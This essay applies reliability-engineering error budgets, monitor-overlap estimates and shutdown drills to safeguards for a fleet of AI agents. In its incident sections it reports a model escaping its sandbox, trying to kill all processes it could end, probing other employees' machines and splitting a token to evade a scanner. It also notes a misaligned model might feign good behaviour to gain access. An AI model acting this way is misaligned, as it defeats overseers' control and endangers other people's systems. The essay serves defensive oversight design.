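Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional approach alone is insufficient for AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. They also often have no agreed right answer to judge its behaviour against, so they compare it with an existing system or rely on experts.

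OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI has not yet reached that goal. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, and it is still working on a framework to codify them.

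The fleet's company can write a more limited safety case now, because its claim concerns one deployment and a miss rate high enough to test. The case should list the mix of demands, the settings and the model versions tested, so that the company knows to test again if any of them changes.

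## Keeping deployed safeguards within the harm limit

A test measures how well the fleet's safeguards work on the day it is run. Afterwards, the company has to notice when they get worse and respond in a way it agreed on beforehand. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use error budgets for both.

### How an error budget works

The engineers set a target for the service, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The target implies an allowance of failures:

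**error budget = (1 − target) × requests in the period**

A service that receives 10 million requests in that time may fail on 10,000 of them. To see whether it is spending this allowance too fast, engineers calculate the burn rate:

burn rate = share of requests that fail ÷ share allowed to fail

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. If 1% of requests fail instead of 0.1%, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. A high burn rate sets off an alert that wakes an engineer, while a slightly raised one can wait until the next working day.

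When the budget is used up, the team typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again. The team agrees on this rule in advance because anyone waiting for a release will have reasons to want an exception. While some budget remains, the team can use it for risky changes.

### One incident spends ten years' allowance

Website failures are frequent, and users notice them within minutes. The fleet's limit is 0.1 severe incidents a year, so one incident uses up ten years of the budget. The usual rule would then require the company to freeze its agents for a decade.

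A year without incidents is only weak evidence that the fleet is within its limit. If the true rate were one incident a year, ten times the limit, the company would still have a 37% chance of a clean year. An incident in a given year is 6.6 times as likely at that rate as at the limit (63% against 9.5%). One incident therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the fleet is over its limit.

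Some incidents may also go unseen, so a budget that counts only known severe incidents could stay full while the safeguards get steadily worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 AI failures from court records, regulatory filings and other public sources. It found that no alert had fired in 19 of them, which people discovered through audits, manual reviews or complaints. That proportion is only a rough guide to how often alerts miss failures, because public records over-represent serious failures and omit any that nobody discovered.

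### Signals that arrive earlier

The company can instead budget for events that happen more often and usually come before an incident. The table shows how many of these events to expect if refusal training, the classifier and the monitor's stage each miss 10% of demands independently.

| Event | Expected number per year |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks a harmful action | 90 |
| Only the monitor and its reviewer stop it | 9 |
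| It gets past every safeguard | 1 |
| It causes a severe incident | 0.1 |

Catches made only by the last stage are the most useful of these, because each is a harmful action that would have gone through if that stage had missed it too. If the company investigates whenever it sees six or more such catches in a quarter, and demands arrive independently, it will investigate needlessly in about 3% of quarters. If the classifier's miss rate triples, the company has about a two-in-three chance of noticing within the first quarter. Severe incidents would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, so the company could take years to notice the change from incidents alone.

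A drop in last-stage catches is harder to interpret, because the earlier stages may have improved or the monitor may have stopped detecting harm. The company can tell which happened by checking whether the last stage still catches the harmful cases planted among its flags.

An error budget works better for lost coverage than for counts of harms, because the company can measure lost coverage without identifying any harmful actions. Under the equal division of the allowed miss rate, about 0.2% of actions, or 200,000 a year, could bypass the classifier and the monitor. A new tool that lets 1% of actions bypass them has a burn rate of 5 and uses up a month's allowance in six days. METR estimated a 10% gap in the monitoring of OpenAI's Codex agents, and a gap that large would use up the month's allowance in about 14 hours. The company can also set an error budget for the servers that several safeguards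 share, using Google's extra-nine rule to choose the target.

The company can also measure alert delay, but it has to time the whole response, not just the acknowledgment. In the September incident at OpenAI that Stan describes, staff acknowledged the alert within 3 minutes but took two and a half hours to end the training run.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a response can meet both timings and still take an hour. The fleet's fault tree assumes that 5% of demands do their damage before anyone can respond, so the company could allow 5% of its responses to planted cases to come too late and investigate if the share rises.

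### Estimating what two monitors both missed

All these signals depend on somebody detecting a problem. If two monitors examine the same actions, the company can use the overlap between their catches to estimate how many harmful actions neither caught. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose that over a year one monitor catches 80 harmful actions and another catches 70, with 56 in common.

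| | Second monitor catches | Second monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **First monitor catches** | 56 | 24 |
| **First monitor misses** | 14 | Unknown |

The first monitor caught 56 of the second one's 70, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all harmful actions, and it caught 80, the total must be 100:

**estimated total = first monitor's catches × second monitor's catches ÷ catches in common = 80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100**

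Together the monitors caught 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 demands out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 6 got past both. The company can also compare that total with its plan, in which 100 demands a year get past refusal training.

Each monitor has to examine every action the agents attempt, including those the classifier blocks, without access to the other's verdict. Reviewers also have to remove false alarms before the total is estimated, because an action that one monitor wrongly flags adds to that monitor's count but not to the overlap, which inflates the estimated total.

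The calculation also assumes that the monitors miss independently. If they tend to catch the same easy cases, the second monitor's 70 catches are easier than average, so the 80% estimate of the first monitor's catch rate is too high and the true number of harmful actions is above 100. For the two overlapping language-model judges in Yang's tests, the odds that one caught a harmful action were about 15 times higher when the other had caught it too. If the catches of the fleet's monitors were as strongly correlated, both would have missed about 90 harmful actions instead of 6, and the first monitor's real catch rate would be about 43%.

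The company can't see this from the counts alone, because all three numbers would be the same if the agents had also taken 40 harmful actions of a kind that neither monitor can detect. The company should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum when dependence is likely to be positive, and use two monitors that work as differently as possible. It would need another source of evidence, such as a random audit, to find harm that neither monitor can detect.

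### Linking an agent's freedom to its budget

An AI company can respond to a shrinking error budget by restricting its agents as well as by delaying releases. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose making an agent's autonomy depend on its remaining error budget. They calculate the budget as reliability engineers do, but with decisions in place of requests, and count invented actions, policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside the agent's permitted scope against it. Agents gain autonomy while enough of the budget remains, return towards human review as it shrinks, and cannot gain more autonomy once it is used up.

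A target of 99.999999% harmless actions would allow the fleet one harmful action a year. This target limits harmful actions as a share of all actions, so a company with a yearly limit would have to tighten the target as the fleet grows.

The larger problem is that only detected failures reduce the budget. If the fleet's monitor stopped working, the budget would look healthy and the agents would gain freedom just when nobody was checking them. A misaligned model might also behave well until it had earned more access. Returning work to human review can also backfire, because overloaded reviewers may catch less. A safer version would automatically restrict the agents after bad signals but give them more freedom only after positive evidence, such as a successful new test of the assembled safeguards.

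Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run the mechanisms behind their principles in large companies. Their three studies instead examine how failures spread between agents and the people and systems around them, what the available tools cover, and how mature public deployments are. They found that 82% of documented agent failures involved more than one of the framework's four layers. This supports monitoring more than single agents, but it is not evidence that budget-linked autonomy reduces harm.

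Bajaj proposes a different failure budget for each category of AI use. The budgets range from 1 failure per 1,000 requests, for decisions such as granting credit, to 100 per 1,000, for experiments. A critical failure counts as three failures, and a low-severity one counts as half a failure. Legal, compliance and product staff help choose the category before anyone chooses a model, so that they have to agree on an acceptable failure rate.

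These allowances are far too loose for severe harm. If each of the fleet's actions counted as a request, the strictest category would permit about 33,000 critical failures a year. Bajaj bases the categories on financial and AI regulation and does not test whether using them prevents failures. The worked example also misstates how much of its budget a credit assistant uses when it has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests. Bajaj's formula gives 5%, but the example reports 50% and a warning. A company that automated such a budget would need to check the calculation as carefully as any other safeguard.

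### Stopping the agents quickly

An agreed action is useful only if the company can carry it out. OpenAI built Control Room to cover every research workload that generates model output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if that permission has been withdrawn. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The software also refuses requests by default if Control Room fails or someone tampers with it. This rule applies to all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to the others.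 Its public services use separate shutdown arrangements.

If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to check it, the final 35 seconds are about 1% of the total. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring system can also pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, which avoids the wait for staff. The fleet's company could do the same for its clearest cases, but it couldn't pause an agent at every flag, because only about 1 flag in 11,000 is real. Refusing further output also doesn't stop a program the agent has already started. A script that is deleting files would keep running unless the company could also end it or withdraw its access.

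A stop mechanism can fail like any other safeguard, as the automatic stop did in September. Telukunta and colleagues recommend running quarterly drills of shutdown switches and recording how long each takes. By the zero-failure rule, the fleet's company would need 29 drills without a failure to support a failure rate below 10%. That would take more than seven years at one drill a quarter, or about seven months at one a week.

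### Replaying past incidents before resuming

After stopping its agents, the company has to decide when they can safely resume. OpenAI faced this decision in 2026 after withdrawing the long-running model from staff. The model had once escaped its sandbox after an hour of trying and posted its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

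Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the model's past misbehaviour against its new monitoring. The monitoring caught more than before, but OpenAI gave no counts of actions caught or missed, so readers can't calculate a catch rate from the replay. The monitoring can also pause a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

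OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but one might have been serious if it had succeeded. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out and never ran. In another case, the model connected to other live machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The fleet's company should count an action against its budget according to the harm it could have done, because a similar command may run next time.

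The catch rate from replays should also include only runs in which the model misbehaves, because the safeguards have nothing to catch in the others. If the fleet's company replays 50 incidents and the agent misbehaves in 30, the catch rate is the share of harmful actions in those 30 runs that the safeguards stop. Counting the other 20 runs as catches would overstate it.

thezvi, commenting on OpenAI's account in July, warned that developers who repeatedly patch the latest problem without finding its underlying cause are "sitting on a time bomb". For the model that split an authentication token to get past a scanner, a patch would recognise that particular split. The company should also test other ways of hiding a token, and keep some of these from the team that builds the scanner.

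Incidents remain useful after a team has fixed them, because the team can use them to detect when a safeguard has got worse. If a classifier caught 45 of 50 recorded harmful actions last month and its new version catches 35, something has gone wrong, even if those 50 are unlike the requests the fleet usually gets.

### When to recalculate the requirements

Some changes make the division of the allowed miss rate out of date even if every safeguard still meets its requirement. The company should list these changes in advance, as it does with the rules for an exhausted budget.

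A new model can change the number of demands, the catch rate of refusal training and the overlap between safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It then extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluations with tools to all uses of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Trying a new model on a small share of traffic is sensible, but one month on 1% of the fleet's traffic would contain less than one demand on average. Such a trial could reveal a broken connection or a very large increase in harmful behaviour, but not a doubling.

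New tools can create a bypass or make each miss more dangerous. If a payment tool raises the chance that an unstopped demand causes a severe incident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5, the allowed joint miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

Doubling the traffic has the same effect under a yearly limit. Each of three independent stages would then have to catch 92.1% of demands instead of 90%. A company that had aimed for 92% would have used almost exactly its whole margin. The monitor would also send its reviewers about 548 flags a day instead of 274. Telukunta and colleagues note that the risk from interactions between agents can grow with the square of the number of agents, because twice as many agents make about four times as many pairs. If these interactions produce some of the fleet's demands, doubling the number of agents could more than double the demands.

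The company should redo the calculation if an incident reveals a shared cause. A fleet that exactly meets its limit should still expect one harmful action a year to get past all three stages, so investigators have to find out whether the three misses had the same cause. If a single disguise defeated all three stages, and the company then finds it in 0.5% of demands, that disguise alone lets through 5 harmful actions a year. The company then has to fix the weakness or add a barrier that the disguise does not affect.

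It must also decide whether the agents keep working in the meantime. The hypothetical developer in the misuse safety case has a month to correct a rising risk, but the fleet's agents can do damage in minutes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed new network controls so that breaching one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.
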